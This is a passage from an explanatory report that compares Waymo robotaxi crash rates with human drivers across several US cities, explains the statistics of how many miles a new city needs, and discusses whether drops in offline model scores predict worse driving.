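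| Area | Million miles | Injury crashes: Waymo | Humans | Serious or fatal injury: Waymo | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

Waymo's injury rates vary much less between areas than human drivers' rates do, and the two areas with the fewest miles don't stand out. Austin has the lowest rate. But Atlanta's rate is based on about seven crashes, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.33 to 1.67, so the true rate there could be lower than Phoenix's measured rate or three times as high.

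Comparing cities by percentage reduction is misleading, for much the same reason that error ratios are misleading in planner tests. Waymo's injury rate is 90 per cent below the human rate in San Francisco and 65 per cent below it in Los Angeles. Most of that difference comes from the human rate, which is 2.7 times as high in San Francisco as in Los Angeles. The human rate also cannot replace a version of Waymo's own system trained in the target city as a reference.

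The figures come from Waymo, though it reports crashes under a federal order and publishes the data so others can check the calculations. The human rates come from police reports. Waymo raises the rate for injury crashes to allow for unreported ones, and weights the rates towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It excludes motorways and can't adjust for the time of day. A peer-reviewed paper by its engineers used the same approach on 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. According to InsideEVs, about 800,000 of those miles were in Austin. At the human rate in the table, that distance would produce between two and three injury crashes, too few for a useful comparison.

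Outside researchers reached a similar overall result. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the crash reports that companies submitted between 2021 and 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Their employer, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), gives the results by city in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers would have had. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin.

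In Waymo's own data, San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes, but in the IIHS study it has the smallest reduction of the three big cities. The two sources count different crashes over different years, and Waymo adjusts for the neighbourhoods it serves. How cities rank on safety therefore depends heavily on the method.

The Austin result is the closest thing in these records to a test of a new city, because service there began only in 2024. It is probably based on about three crashes, since the study's overall figures imply a human rate of about 4 reportable crashes per million miles and Waymo had driven less than a million miles there. With one fewer crash, the 4 per cent increase would have been a reduction of about a third. Waymo's later results in Austin are much better, but it is unclear from them whether the system improved or the early result was bad luck.

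### Why the fleets do not settle the question

Fleet records measure the performance of a whole service, while academic studies mostly test a model that has not been prepared for the new city. Before opening a service, a company can map the streets, collect local recordings and drive with a person at the wheel. Waymo's 2019 public dataset already included recordings from Phoenix and San Francisco, where its public driverless service began in 2020 and 2022 respectively, so its later driving in those cities was not zero-shot transfer as research defines it.

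A robotaxi also drives only in areas and conditions its operator chooses. For example, none of the cities in Waymo's comparison has much snow. In a confusing situation, the car can request more information from a remote worker, and Waymo says this help is part of why it has been able to expand safely. A model could lose accuracy in a new city without causing more crashes, because the service avoids the hardest streets or a person helps with unusual cases.

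Low crash rates in Austin could come from a model that transfers well, a model that Waymo retrained on local data, or a weak model with good safeguards. High rates could also come from difficult streets or other drivers' mistakes. To separate these explanations, researchers would need the deployed system's offline scores in each city, before and after it received local data, and Waymo's published crash data do not include them. The evidence also covers only one company. According to IIHS, other operators do not disclose their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

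Individual incidents are even harder to interpret. Aich and colleagues cite a 2024 account of a Waymo car that became confused behind a trailer carrying a tree. Such loads are rare everywhere, so the incident would be evidence of a problem with new cities only if the same system handled similar trailers in familiar ones. Similarly, a car might drive into a flooded street because the place is unfamiliar, because the hazard was missing from all the training data, or because a warning about a closed road came late. Such reports will also become more frequent as a service grows, even if the rate per mile stays the same.

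### How many miles a new city needs

Serious crashes are so rare that a new service can run for a long time without one, even if it is no safer than human drivers. If crashes happen independently at a rate r per mile, the probability of none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. After n miles without a crash, the rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

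Waymo's records show no serious or fatal injury crashes in three areas. In Los Angeles, the rule puts the rate below 0.045 per million miles, well under the human rate of 0.15. In Austin, the upper limit is 0.14 and the human rate is 0.17, so the result is only just convincing. The stricter two-sided interval that Waymo uses would raise the Austin limit to 0.175. In Atlanta, the limit is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22, so Waymo's system could still be worse than human drivers at avoiding serious injuries there, even with no such crashes on record.

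The same rule gives the number of crash-free miles a fleet would have to drive in one new city to show that its crash rate is below the human rate. The table assumes a fleet that covers 20 million miles a year. The first two human rates are for Austin, and the third is a round number for illustration.

| Type of crash | Human rate per million miles | Crash-free miles needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
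| Any injury, mostly minor | 3.25 | 0.9 million | 17 days |
| Serious injury or death | 0.17 | 18 million | 11 months |
| Death | 0.01 | 300 million | 15 years |

Waymo has driven too few miles, even in all its cities combined, for a meaningful comparison of fatal crashes, so it does not report them separately. Over 15 years, it would also replace its software many times, so the early miles would be weak evidence of how the current version performs.

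These distances are minimums because they assume no crashes, and even a safe fleet may have one. If a fleet's true injury crash rate is 80 per cent below that of human drivers, it still has about a 45 per cent chance of at least one injury crash in its first 0.9 million miles. A single fatal crash raises the distance needed for fatal crashes from 300 million miles to about 470 million.

A fleet can also be safer than human drivers in a new city and still crash more often than it did at home. If a fleet had 0.56 injury crashes per million miles at home, as Waymo does in Phoenix, and a rate 50 per cent higher in a new city, it would need to drive about 50 million miles there to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. Waymo has driven about 30 million in Austin and Atlanta combined. If crash rates rose only as much as forecasting errors did in *Shifts*, by 31 to 40 per cent at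 most, it would probably take a long time to detect the increase from the fleet's records in a new city.

Waymo has also simulated its system in reconstructions of fatal crashes between human drivers. It reports that the system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This method does not require waiting for the system to be involved in fatal crashes. But the reconstructed crashes took place in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb where the company had long been driving, so they do not test the system in an unfamiliar city.

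### What to do with a drop in an offline score

Offline losses are worth taking seriously partly for practical reasons. Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes to calculate a detector's offline scores, but three days to test it in the simulator. A company can also run the offline test before any passenger or pedestrian is at risk. Fleet data can't replace it, because a problem shows up there only after crashes have happened. In simulators, very poor offline scores have also accompanied very poor driving.

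The opposing case is that the size of a drop can't be converted into a crash rate. A detector can lose most of its AP because its boxes are too small, and a forecaster can have a higher error and still help the car drive better. A small drop is even less informative, as the two planners with equal errors in Town 2 show. Offline rankings are also unreliable when the models are similar. Codevilla and colleagues compared models that differed in one setting at a time, and the model with the lowest squared error was the best driver in only 6 of 12 cases. The model with the fewest frames in which the error exceeded a tenth of the true steering angle was the best driver in 10.

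People who hold either position can treat an offline loss as a reason to investigate. If a detector's AP falls by half in a new city, its engineers should delay the launch until they know whether it is missing nearby pedestrians or drawing boxes that are too short around parked cars. If AP hardly falls, they still need closed-loop tests. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends at least one test on real recordings and at least one in which the surrounding traffic reacts, since neither kind covers everything.

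Researchers could test the link more directly with nuPlan, which has recordings and simulated traffic for Boston and Singapore. They could train 20 planners in each city, then measure how much worse each planner does in the other city than the planners trained there, once on recordings and once in closed-loop simulation. The correlation between the two losses would show whether a larger offline loss after a change of city means worse driving. None of the studies described here has made this comparison.
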